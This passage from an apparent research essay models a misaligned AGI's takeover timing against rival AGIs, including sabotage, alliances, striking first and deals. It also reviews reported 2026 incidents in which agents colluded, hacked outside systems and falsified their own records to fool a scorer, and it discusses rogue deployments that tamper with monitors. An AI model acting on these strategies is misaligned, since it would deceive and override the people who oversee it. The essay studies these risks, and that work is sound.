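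Suppose the front-runner has 100 secret ideas and the follower gains 100 ideas a year, so the lead is one year. If progress becomes ten times faster and the front-runner still has only 100 secrets, the follower gains 1,000 ideas a year and catches up in about five weeks. The front-runner would need 1,000 secrets to stay a year ahead, and adding 100 a year to its advantage, it would take nine years to reach that number. According to Kokotajlo, keeping a three-year lead through a gradual takeoff is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one would have been in the twentieth century.

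Faster progress also shrinks the lead that a project needs to dominate the world. In Kokotajlo's original argument, a tenfold speed-up reduces it from 30 years to three. The same speed-up cuts a front-runner's one-year lead to about five weeks, so the front-runner still has a thirtieth of the lead it needs. So if the stock of secrets stays the same, the speed-up brings the front-runner no closer to domination.

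One reader of the review observed that leaks and spying may not speed up along with research, so secrets could accumulate faster than anyone can steal them. Kokotajlo agreed that this would matter but wasn't sure it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of the lead. He also thought that a corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive strategic advantage.

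How soon a second AGI arrives depends only on the lead in time, so the correction is good news for anyone hoping for one. But faster progress would probably shorten the window before catastrophe as well as the lead. If both shrink tenfold, a follower who would have been too late is still too late. Followers benefit most if software progress speeds up but the takeover has to wait for something slow, such as building robots.

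If the front-runner's own AI does most of the research, only the front-runner speeds up at first. In the comments on *Superintelligence 7* (2014), her reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, Katja Grace pointed out that until an AI does most of the work of improving itself, most of its improvement comes from the rest of the world, so the rest of the world should be improving about as fast. That reasoning no longer applies once the AI improves mainly through its own efforts. Followers with their own AI researchers would speed up too, but later.

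Christiano, commenting on the same guide, thought an abrupt change could give one company a decisive advantage. If AI research suddenly became the most valuable activity in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. He considered this fairly unlikely, partly because people would probably see the change coming.

Forecasters still disagree about how likely a decisive advantage is. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that if AI systems fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, software will probably progress rapidly afterwards, making a decisive strategic advantage more likely. One set of guesses in its appendix puts the chance that some country gains such an advantage at 90% if automation comes by the end of 2027, 75% if it comes by 2035 and 60% if it comes by 2045. The note describes its estimates as very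 rough. They are also about countries, and a country that dominates the world could easily contain several companies that each have an AGI.

### How far behind followers were in 2026

Researchers can so far measure the gap only between today's models, not between AGIs. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared the best closed models with the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In May 2026 they reported that open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. The average difference was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found an average gap of three months.

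Chinese companies, which build many of the best open-weight models, have been somewhat further behind American ones. Epoch AI found that they had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

A leading American company's closest competitors are usually other American companies, which seem to be even closer behind. The lead on Epoch's index changed hands 17 times between February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026. The median model led for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Epoch AI notes that no model since GPT-4 has led for nearly as long, and that OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months.

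Seven weeks in first place is not quite the same as a seven-week lead over rivals, because a model also loses first place when its own developer releases a better one. A rival that overtakes the leader must also have caught up somewhat earlier, perhaps with a model it had not yet released.

The size of the gap also depends on the test. On a benchmark that tests whether models understand photos of furniture assembly, open-weight models trail by about seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, reports that the gap on Epoch's index has been three to seven months since the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. But it describes the index as an incomplete measure, because the index tests models in a simple standard setup, while developers train them to work with more elaborate coding tools.

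Most of these figures measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. yaroslavvb (2026) found in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched the score of GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was nine points ahead. The relevant lead is the time GLM's developers would need to gain those nine points. It will be about 3.4 months if they keep pace with the frontier, and longer if the frontier has just sped up and they haven't.

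In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (August 2026) described the previous two months as a breakout period for open models. They believed that nobody had done economically valuable work with R1, but that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic so much money. This is some evidence that followers are catching up on useful work as well as on benchmarks.

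### Why the first AGI's lead could be longer

These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. A company may keep its best model to itself for months to check its safety, save chips or use it for research. In Kokotajlo's 2019 scenario, the leading AI companies "go quiet" early in the takeoff, still learning from public research but no longer contributing to it. If the front-runner holds its models back three months longer than its rivals, its true lead is three months longer than it appears from published scores. Rivals can hide their progress too, so the scores could also overstate the lead.

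Secrecy also makes it harder for followers to improve. Bostrom compared followers to racing cyclists, who ride more easily close behind the leader but lose the shelter if they drop too far back. A leader that has moved to a very different technology may make discoveries that followers can't use until they make the same move. The measured gaps come from a period when leading developers used broadly similar methods, so they are weak evidence of how long copying a breakthrough would take.

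Having more chips could also lengthen a developer's lead. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom expects that if all developers have the same algorithms, the remaining differences between them will come mainly from computing power and data. More developers would then be close to the frontier. Large projects have a much bigger advantage if every project has to make all the discoveries itself.

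Developers catching up to a leading AI model have so far needed surprisingly little computing power. The open-weight model Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it on Epoch AI's index. Epoch estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took less than a tenth of the computing power used to train GPT-5, though its figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Matching an old result takes less computing power than producing it the first time, because methods have improved and somebody has already shown what works.

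An AGI developer needs chips to run its AGI as well as to train it. If two companies have equally capable AGIs, the one with ten times as many chips can run about ten times as many copies. It could use them to do more research and pull further ahead, or to protect itself against the other company's AGI. A second AGI might therefore arrive four months after the first but take years to become a serious counterweight to it.

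### Shortcuts for followers and obstacles in their way

The quickest way to get a second AGI is to steal the first, because anyone who copies the file containing the trained model needs only suitable chips and enough skill to run it. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* says American AI projects probably won't be secure enough to stop China from tracking their technical developments. Tracking a project is easier than stealing its model, but it can still save a follower months of work on approaches that fail.

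History gives mixed evidence on how much stolen secrets help rivals. Kokotajlo notes that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. But England's laws to keep its early industrial technology at home did not stop entrepreneurs and spies from smuggling out the blueprints and expertise. He thinks one AI project can keep secrets better than a whole economy can. However, many AI companies already have many chips, so a stolen AGI would probably be useful to them sooner than stolen bomb designs were to the Soviets. It would be a copy, so it would have the same flaws as the original.

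A legal or semi-legal shortcut is *distillation*, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Epoch AI asked in an April 2026 newsletter whether Chinese and open-model companies could compete with the frontier this way. Distillation works only if the follower can get those answers, so the four-month gap may depend partly on the leading companies' decision to sell access to their best models. If the first AGI's developer kept it in-house, followers would have only older systems to imitate.

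A company that keeps its AGI to itself gives up a lot of money. Projects that sell their innovations may outcompete projects that hoard them, which Kokotajlo's review lists among the factors that might shorten a lead. A government or a very patient investor could make up for the lost income.

Even a follower that knows exactly what to do has to train a model. If a large training run takes three months, a company that starts one on the day the first AGI appears will wait three months for the result. Any second AGI that appears sooner must come from a run that was already under way, from improvements to an existing model or from theft. Training time also limits how far leads can shrink when progress speeds up. In the example above, a lead of one year fell to five weeks, but a follower that still had to start a three-month run would need at least three months.

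The first AGI may also try to slow its rivals down. Bostrom lists sabotage as one option for a leader that is far enough ahead. A misaligned AGI could delay a rival company without destroying it. If the AGI corrupted a three-month training run and the developers noticed only when they tested the model, they would lose at least three months. But if they discovered the sabotage, they would know that something hostile was interfering with AI projects, and that risk may deter the AGI.

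The first AGI could reach the same goal legally by giving its developer good business advice. Big companies with a technological lead often lobby for regulations that make it harder for competitors to enter the market. A project known to be ahead also attracts talent and investment more easily, and more users may give it more data. Nobody would find it suspicious if an AGI helped its company do these things.

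### How many rivals fit into the window

A simple example shows how strongly the number of rivals depends on the length of the window. Suppose the second AGI arrives four months after the first, in line with the gap between closed and open-weight models in 2026, and that another follows every two months. If *W* is the window in months and at least four, then

Number of rivals = 1 + (*W* − 4) ÷ 2, rounded down

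A window of three weeks holds no rivals, six months holds two and three years holds 17.

The first AGI's advantage might also grow. It might depend on a breakthrough that takes followers a full year to copy, or sabotage and a chip shortage might make every follower half as fast. Or the first rival might arrive when expected, but the wait for each later rival might be 50% longer than the one before, because the leaders buy up the chips and hire the talent.

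| Assumption | 3 weeks | 6 months | 1 year | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rival after 4 months, then one every 2 months | 0 | 2 | 5 | 17 |
| First rival after 12 months, then one every 2 months | 0 | 0 | 1 | 13 |
| All followers half as fast | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| First rivals after 4 and 6 months, then waits grow by half each time | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Under every assumption, several rivals reach AGI within a three-year window, but none do within three weeks. With a six-month window, a moderate change in the first AGI's advantage determines whether any rival reaches AGI.

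The three-week result is not certain either. If progress became ten times faster for everyone and the front-runner's stock of secrets stayed the same, the first rival would arrive after about 12 days and another every six days after that, so two would arrive within three weeks. This would require followers to improve their existing models, since they would have no time to train new ones.

Seventeen is probably too many for three years. The changes at the top of Epoch's index mostly show new models, and the same company can release several in a year. There may not be 17 organisations with the money and chips to build an AGI independently.

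Later followers may also be slower than earlier ones. After the first American bomb in 1945, the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960, China in 1964 and India in 1974. The gaps were irregular, ranging from three to ten years. AGI should spread more easily than nuclear weapons if the software leaks or a developer publishes it, but the additional AGIs would be copies of an existing system.

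The exact number of other AGIs matters less after the first few, since the big change is from none to one or two. The counts are also based on a window whose length doesn't depend on how many rivals are coming. But a misaligned AGI could make the same estimate, and if it expects its first rival in four months, it may act before then.

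## How rival AGIs change when the first one would act

A misaligned AGI that cannot yet defeat humanity has good reasons to wait, because it can use the time to grow stronger, correct its own faults and test its plans in secret. But developers keep building AGIs in the meantime, and any that want a different future also threaten it. People will probably defeat it if it attacks too early, but it may lose to another AGI if it waits too long.

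A simple model captures the dilemma. Let *P* be the chance that the AGI would defeat humanity if it attacked now, and *N* the number of AGIs, itself included, that would then fight each other for control. If they are all equally likely to win that fight,

Chance of final victory = *P* ÷ *N*

Both numbers grow while the AGI waits. Since real AGIs would differ in strength, *N* is best treated as an effective number. It grows more slowly than the actual number of AGIs if earlier AGIs can use their head start. It grows faster if later ones have fewer bugs, better methods and more resources.

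The model assumes that every AGI maximises a single goal that is incompatible with anyone else's. The usual illustration is one AGI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another that wants to turn it into pencils. This is a strong assumption, and dropping it can greatly change the best time to attack.

### Patient and desperate AGIs

The table shows the AGI's chance of final victory in two cases. In the first, *P* starts at 1% and doubles every year until it reaches 100%, while *N* starts at one and grows by half each year. The second case swaps the two growth rates. The numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured either rate.

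| Years of waiting | *P* doubles yearly, *N* grows by half | *P* grows by half, *N* doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 0.56% |
| 4 | 3.2% | 0.32% |
| 6 | 5.6% | 0.18% |
| 6.6 | 6.8% | 0.15% |
| 8 | 3.9% | 0.10% |

If the AGI's power grows faster than the competition, it should wait until *P* reaches 100%, after about 6.6 years, and then attack. It will have about 14 rivals by then, so its chance of final victory will be only about 7%, but that is seven times its initial chance. Waiting longer would only add rivals.

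If the competition grows faster than the AGI improves, each year of waiting cuts the AGI's chance of success by a quarter. It does best to attack on its first day, even with only a 1% chance of succeeding. The same is true if it starts with a 10% or a 0.001% chance. So AGIs that improve slowly have the most reason to attack early.

If there were many desperate AGIs, they would attack one after another. If each attack had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 69 attacks succeeds would be about 50%. In practice, people would probably improve their defences after the first few.

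Competition also makes patient AGIs take bigger risks. When *N* grows by half each year, it doubles in about 1.7 years, so an AGI should accept a plan with half the chance of defeating humanity if it can attack more than 1.7 years sooner. A plan with a 50% chance of defeating humanity after three years would give it a 15% chance of final victory, more than twice its chance if it waited 6.6 years and was certain to defeat humanity.

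In the model, *N* grows smoothly, but real rivals arrive one at a time, and the first reduces the AGI's chance of success the most. In the earlier example, one rival appears after four months and another every two months after that. If *P* doubles yearly, the AGI's chance is 1.3% just before the first rival appears. It halves when the rival arrives and does not return to 1.3% for more than five years. An AGI in this position should either attack within four months or wait more than five years.

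The long wait looks much better if few organisations can build an AGI. With at most five rivals, *N* stops at six, and the AGI ends up with a 17% chance. But the model leaves out the risk that people discover the AGI's plans before then, and it assumes that *P* eventually reaches 100%. If taking over the world is hard enough, *P* might never rise above 10%, or even above 0.0001%.

### Its own successor as a rival

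An AGI's competitors include later versions of itself. Developers regularly replace their models to fix bugs and adjust behaviour, and an adjustment may change what the AGI wants. An AGI that wants blue paperclips gets nothing if its successor fills the universe with red ones. The successor will also have better training data and newer methods, so the older version will probably lose unless it acts first, for example by escaping, sabotaging the new version or pretending to be it.

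A test version has even less time to act, since its developer will almost certainly alter or replace it. Its deadline is the next update, which may come well before any other company has an AGI.

The older version might instead make sure that its successor shares its goals. OpenBrain's misaligned AI tries this in the AI Futures Project's scenarios, where it does much of the research that produces the next model. *Making deals with early schemers*, a Redwood Research post about AI systems that plot against people but are too weak to take over, argues that if the developer failed to align the AI, it is unclear why the AI would do better with its successor.

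An AGI that can't align its successor has much the same problem as its developer. It may decide to take over as soon as it can, partly to stop people from building a more powerful system that neither it nor they can control.

### Slowing rivals, joining them or ganging up

A desperate AGI might improve its odds by slowing the arrival of rivals. It could sabotage other projects or frighten people into stopping them. For example, it might arrange for a competing AGI to carry out an attack that kills hundreds or thousands of people, so that governments restrict new AI systems but keep existing ones that seem safe.

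Suppose *N* doubles yearly and *P* grows by half, and the AGI manages to slow the growth of *N* after three years. Doing so makes people more alert, which halves *P*, but *N* then grows by only a fifth each year. The AGI's chance of final victory drops to 0.2% and then climbs for ten years to 2%, twice its chance on the first day. If the slowdown takes six years to arrange, too many rivals already exist, and the AGI's chance never gets above 0.6% even if *P* doesn't fall. In that case, it should have attacked at the start.

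AGIs could also cooperate. If several share their knowledge, *P* may grow faster for all of them, and together they might threaten any AGI that refuses to join. This is probably the worst outcome for people, because a group can check its members' plans for mistakes and wait until it is almost sure to win.

Such a group has plenty of reasons to break up. A fast-growing member is happy to wait, but a slow-growing one falls further behind its partners every day. Some members may need humans alive. An AGI whose goal is to keep people permanently drugged and happy, for example, would have to stop any partner that wanted to kill everyone. A member could also try to win people's trust by reporting the others.

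An AGI would lose less by waiting if it could develop a weapon that defeated humans and rival AGIs at once. But its rivals would know this too, so everyone else would target whichever AGI came close to building one. The weaker AGIs might join forces against it, even helping humans if necessary, and then turn on the next leader, as players do in many board games.

Much of this would be hard to hide. The model therefore suggests that a slow takeover would come with many *warning shots*, visible incidents that people survive and can learn from. AI projects might fail for no clear reason, older AIs might sabotage newer ones, and AGIs might accuse one another of plotting.

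That prediction is much stronger for desperate AGIs than for patient ones. An AGI whose power grows faster than its rivals' has a strong reason to stay quiet until it can win, so a long calm could mean that AGIs are harmless or that the most dangerous one is waiting. Repeated failed attacks wouldn't show whether a dangerous AGI was still waiting, because they would mostly come from AGIs that couldn't wait.

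### What an AGI gains by striking first

Whether an alliance lasts depends partly on what a member gains by betraying it. The table below gives made-up percentage chances of final victory for two AGIs that can either wait and grow stronger together or strike each other. The first number in each cell is for AGI A and the second for AGI B.

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 50 : 50 | 10 : 51 |
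| **A strikes** | 51 : 10 | 20 : 20 |

If B waits, A gets 51 by striking and 50 by waiting. If B strikes, A gets 20 by striking and 10 by waiting. A does better by striking whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both strike and get 20 each, though each would have gotten 50 if both had waited. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

A small cost to striking would end the prisoner's dilemma, because striking a partner that waits gains only one point. If every strike cost the attacker five points, perhaps because it alerted humans, striking a waiting partner would be worth 46, less than the 50 from waiting. An AGI that expected its partner to wait should then wait too. Striking back would still be worth 15, more than the 10 from doing nothing, so an AGI that expected an attack should strike. This would make the game a coordination problem,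 in which each AGI wants to do what the other does.

If a strike costs *c* points, with *c* between 1 and 10, an AGI should wait only if it thinks the chance that its partner will wait is more than

(10 − *c*) ÷ 9

With a penalty of two points, waiting is better only if an AGI is at least 89% confident that its partner will also wait. With a penalty of five, the threshold falls to 56%. Above ten points, waiting is better whatever the partner does. A small penalty is therefore enough to make peace possible, but keeping it still requires each AGI to be highly confident that the other will wait.

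A credible commitment could work without any penalty. If each AGI could bind itself to wait provided the other did the same, neither would have to give up 30 points for fear of losing 40. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes such conditional commitments as one way for AI systems to escape a prisoner's dilemma.

The two AGIs' chances of final victory in the table add up to 100% if both wait, 61% if one strikes and 40% if both do. The remaining chance when one or both strike presumably goes to humans or to other AGIs, so a lasting alliance would be bad for people even if its members plan to fight later.

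### Why fight when they could make a deal?

More than one goal may be able to win. For example, a paperclip maximiser and a pencil maximiser could divide the universe 70:30, in proportion to their strength. They might also agree to a *values handshake*, in which they build a new AGI that pursues a mixture of their goals.

The case for such deals draws on an older puzzle about war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) observed that because wars are costly, both sides should prefer to agree on a settlement beforehand. In his example, two countries can either agree on how to split $100 or each pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each country, so any split that gives each more than $30 is better for both.

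This can work even when the prize can't be divided. The two sides could take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did with construction contracts. But Jesse Clifton explains in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that whoever loses the draw has no reason to accept the result unless something binds them to it. Powell (2006) similarly argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that disputes over indivisible things are really disputes in which neither side can commit itself.

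Fearon concluded that rational opponents fight mainly because they have private information that they are tempted to misrepresent, or because they can't trust each other to keep a deal.

Private information matters because each side may overestimate its chances of winning. If both countries in the example are sure they will win, both expect to gain $80 from fighting, and no split of $100 can satisfy them both. Before their war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked immediately. Japan could not correct the Russians' mistake by explaining its plans, since that would have made the plans less likely to work. An AGI with a secret way into its rival's computers would have the same problem, because proving that it could break in would help the rival keep it out.

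Fearon illustrates the lack of trust with two gunslingers. Each prefers peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise not to shoot. Expecting to meet again doesn't solve this, because a dead gunslinger can't punish a broken promise, and neither can an AGI that its partner has deleted.

A peaceful split lasts only if each side's share is worth at least as much as it could get by striking first. In the payoff table, each AGI needs at least 51 points, but there are only 100 to divide. If a first strike were worth 49, a 50:50 split would be stable. The argument that betrayal is inevitable therefore depends on a shortfall of two points in a table of made-up numbers.

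Fearon doubted that the advantage of striking first often causes wars by itself. European leaders in July 1914 believed strongly in that advantage, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thought the advantage was more likely to make other disputes harder to settle. He also thought that a few states could usually solve a pure coordination problem by talking. AGIs hiding from humans may find this harder, since any message between them could expose them.

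### Deals with rivals that do not exist yet

Fearon's account of preventive war comes closer to the first AGI's dilemma. A declining power may attack a rising one, even if it doesn't expect the other to attack, because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once the other is stronger. A promise of good treatment doesn't help if the rising power will have no reason to keep it. Rivals could therefore make an AGI hurry without threatening to destroy it, if they will leave it with a much smaller share than it might win today.

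In principle, a rising power can avoid war by limiting its own growth. But many of the first AGI's future rivals don't exist yet, so it can't bargain with them. Only the people building these rivals could offer to slow their development, and the AGI would have to reveal something about its goals to ask them.

Humans are also losing power relative to AGIs, since AGIs are likely to keep improving. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that this gives humans a reason to strike early, and that an AGI may expect this and strike even earlier. He thinks sudden jumps in capability are especially dangerous because gradual changes leave more room for bargaining. Countries face similar temptations to strike early. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* claims there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. Such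 a war might force an AGI to act within days, even if it had planned to wait for years.

AGIs might be much better than people at solving these problems. Clifton suggests they could give rivals copies of themselves to inspect, or build a successor designed to follow a treaty. To protect secrets, the copies could examine each other and report only what the AGIs need to reach a deal. DiGiovanni and Clifton study a formal version of this idea in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*. An inspector would still have to make sure it had received a true copy and not a harmless fake.

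Early AGIs may not be able to do any of this. Clifton warns that they might learn to start destructive conflicts before they learn to redesign themselves or understand each other's inner workings. Even if they could build more transparent successors, they might fall dangerously behind in the time it took. So the tools that could prevent a fight may not exist in the first months or years after AGI, when the first AGI has to decide whether to wait.

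Better commitments can also cause fights. An AGI gains an advantage by committing to a demand before its rival does, because the rival then has to take that demand into account. *The Commitment Races problem* argues that this could push AGIs to make commitments before thinking them through. If two AGIs each commit to taking 70% of the universe, neither can back down.

In the AI Futures Project's story of competing companies, OpenBrain's misaligned AI expects to be shut down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and allies with the misaligned AI at DeepCent. Each would betray the other if it could seize power alone, but neither ever can, so the alliance lasts. Late in 2027, the two AIs estimate their chance of a takeover at only 10%, and they expect it to fall because an American AI with far more chips is about to overtake them.

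In one story, two AIs try to turn countries against each other, and when the conflict doesn't spread far enough, they threaten to use their weapons. The American AI, which is aligned with its developers, lets them have three-quarters of space in return for leaving Earth alone. The three then design a new AI to enforce the agreement. Kokotajlo finds these events a bit too fast and too optimistic, though he says similar things happen quite often in the exercises his group runs. The simple model would have the two AIs attack at once, but the story suggests that an AGI with poor odds can bargain by threatening the damage it could do before it lost.

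### AGIs that want less than everything

A deal becomes much more attractive if the AGI is not an unbounded maximiser. Suppose the value it places on a share of the universe is the square root of that share, so that a quarter is worth half as much as the whole. It would then accept a guaranteed 0.01% of the universe in place of a 1% chance of all of it. An AGI that valued its share in direct proportion to its size would demand at least 1%.

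A comment on *Making deals with early schemers* makes the same point without the arithmetic. Buying off such AI systems would take a tiny fraction of future resources, so failing to make them credible offers would waste a great deal of value. Making the offers credible is difficult, because an AGI that gives up its best chance to attack has little power to enforce the deal later.

Impatience can make an AGI more or less likely to attack early. If *P* doubles yearly and *N* grows by half, each year of waiting raises its chance of final victory by a third. An AGI that values a victory next year at less than three-quarters of a victory today should therefore attack immediately. But an impatient AGI may also care little about controlling the universe for billions of years, which is most of what a takeover offers. If it mainly wants to finish this week's task, it has little reason to attempt a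 takeover that carries a 99% chance of people shutting it down.

AGI copies that share goals should count as one competitor in the model. Even if there are a thousand of them, *N* stays at one and they can wait until *P* reaches 100%. People would then have a long time before a catastrophe but get few warning shots. If each copy cares mainly about its own survival, however, the copies are rivals, and any of them may decide that waiting is too risky.

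The same comment also suggests that developers might make successive generations less likely to share goals by changing the training data and the order in which models see it. An AGI that can't count on its successors to share its goals has more reason to accept a deal, but also more reason to attack before they arrive. The method is therefore safest while an attack would almost certainly fail.

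## How long people take to notice and decide

A misaligned AGI can choose when to attack, but people can respond only once they know about the danger. They have to detect that something is wrong, trace it to a particular AI system, agree on what it means and authorise a response. These four delays make up *D*, so

Usable time = *W* − (detection + attribution + agreement + authorisation)

Some steps can overlap. For example, a company might switch a system off before it understands what the system did. But every other step has to wait for detection, and an AGI can delay detection more than any other step by hiding its aims.

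Suppose the window is three years and people first notice something wrong after 33 months. If the other steps take ten weeks, about three weeks remain for the response. If the window is only six months but people notice the danger after one month, the same ten-week delay leaves about twelve weeks, four times as long.

This calculation treats *W* as fixed, but discovery could change it. An AGI that learns people have discovered it has less reason to wait and may attack at once. People might also switch it off and prevent the catastrophe.

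Nobody has measured these delays for an AGI. But in 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into other organisations' computers, and enough dates are public to show how long people took to notice and then to decide what to do.

### The signs before the Hugging Face attack

The agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, its staff had seen related behaviour well before then:

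- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to agents taking a cybersecurity test, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop.
- On 5 July, after another alert, responders found that someone had gained administrator access to an internal system. They took it offline, made some fixes and let the tests resume on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again the next day.

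If detection means that somebody saw the behaviour, it happened 46 days before the attack. But the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or realise that communication between agents mattered. OpenAI concedes that some of these signs could have led to an earlier response.

Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*). On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it didn't know whose agent it was (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's report dates this contact to 17 July, but *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates it to 16 July.

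OpenAI discovered the truth partly by luck. On 19 July it received an alert about other activity by its agents inside its own systems. The next day, responders found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had collected and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two because of the attack. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

Attribution was quick once the two companies compared their records, but other facts took longer to settle. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face later corrected its account of how long the attack lasted and, on 30 July, its account of third parties' role.

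OpenAI needed nine days after attribution to find and stop the models, even though it owned them and the computers they ran on. By 23 July, its teams had reported that they had stopped all work using the family of models mainly responsible, but on 29 July they shut down another version that they had missed.

### The Medicare portal

The other incident took much longer to come to light. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events that followed, using emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

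OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past training and test runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Nobody noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed on 15 September that the portal had a vulnerability, and the prime minister's office found out nine days after the email arrived.

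| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Breach begins | 11 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI notices suspicious activity | 19 July (8 days later) | by 12 August (54 days) |
| OpenAI knows its agents were responsible | 20 July (9 days) | by 12 August (54 days) |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July (9 days) | 10 September (83 days) |
| The public learns whose agents did it | 21 July (10 days) | later in September (about three months) |

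(Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the breach to 18 June, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports. That was the date in the United States, and counting from it makes the delay in telling the victim 84 days.)

The table leaves out the signs OpenAI's staff saw in May and June, because they came before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in its own records, so attribution took no extra time, but it then took another 29 days to tell the victim. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing that employees had treated the breach as a technical problem and wanted to discuss it with their technical counterparts, according to TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza*. He admitted this was a mistake.

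The Medicare breach came 22 days before the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI did not record it until about three weeks after tracing that attack. If the company had noticed the breach immediately, it would have had another warning, more serious than a message board.

### Agreeing on what an incident means

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack began. OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

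Even experts who followed the news misunderstood the incident at first. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra says she had a fundamentally wrong picture of it when she began investigating at the end of July. She expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately and were trying to steal the answers to their tests. Instead, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were working together, and 700 of them joined the attack. Most of those 700 were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

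METR wants future investigations to go deeper and establish whether agents deceived people, whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, and which part of their training caused the behaviour. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could provide the basic facts sooner (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). If catastrophe came six weeks after the first AGI, people might have to act before the full results arrived.

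People may also disagree when they know the same facts. OpenAI describes the attack as a by-product of models trying to solve their tests. Cotra feels it is more than halfway from the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier to a full AI takeover. A commenter on her post suggests a simpler explanation, that the system is just trying very hard to complete its task and finds it useful to hide information.

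If the problem is a badly secured test, the company can fix the test and carry on, as OpenAI did on 7 July. But better security only limits the damage if the problem is what the model is willing to do. A misaligned AGI would benefit from encouraging the company to blame the test, and a company with a product to release might be easily persuaded.

### Systems that try to stay hidden

People might respond much faster to an attack that obviously threatened them than they did to these incidents, which did little lasting damage. Albanese called the direct consequences of the Medicare breach minor. The incidents also were not takeover attempts, and the agents weren't trying to stay hidden for years.

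However, these measurements come only from incidents that somebody has discovered. If an agent broke into a system in June and nobody has noticed yet, that delay is already longer than the one in the Medicare case, but it isn't in the table. The average delay across all incidents is therefore probably longer than the average across the known ones.

On the second-to-last day of their investigation, Cotra and her colleagues discovered that some of the Hugging Face agents had been working on ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts the team studied contained false records. The agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, but human investigators rely on the same records. The cases the team found were small and fairly obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out more extensive falsification, which might have been harder to spot.

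The investigators also had help from AI systems. In a post that The Code reproduces, one investigator explains that the team had no strong reason to think these systems would sabotage the investigation. People investigating an AGI could not assume they were safe from sabotage if copies of the AGI, or models it had helped to train, were doing the analysis. The investigator expects such incidents to become harder to understand.

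Cotra thinks frontier agents will probably be able to set up a lasting "rogue deployment" inside an AI company within six months. In a rogue deployment, copies of an AI keep running without the company's knowledge. These copies could recruit newer models and tamper with the systems meant to find them. Meanwhile, the company would hand more of its work to AI, and governments and armies might come to depend on the same AI systems. People might see nothing alarming until late in this process, and by then the AGI could be very hard to remove.

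Her forecast covers what agents will be able to do, and they might never try it. But it shows how an AGI could use up most of a long window without launching an attack that people could treat as a warning.

### Whether one incident speeds up the response to the next

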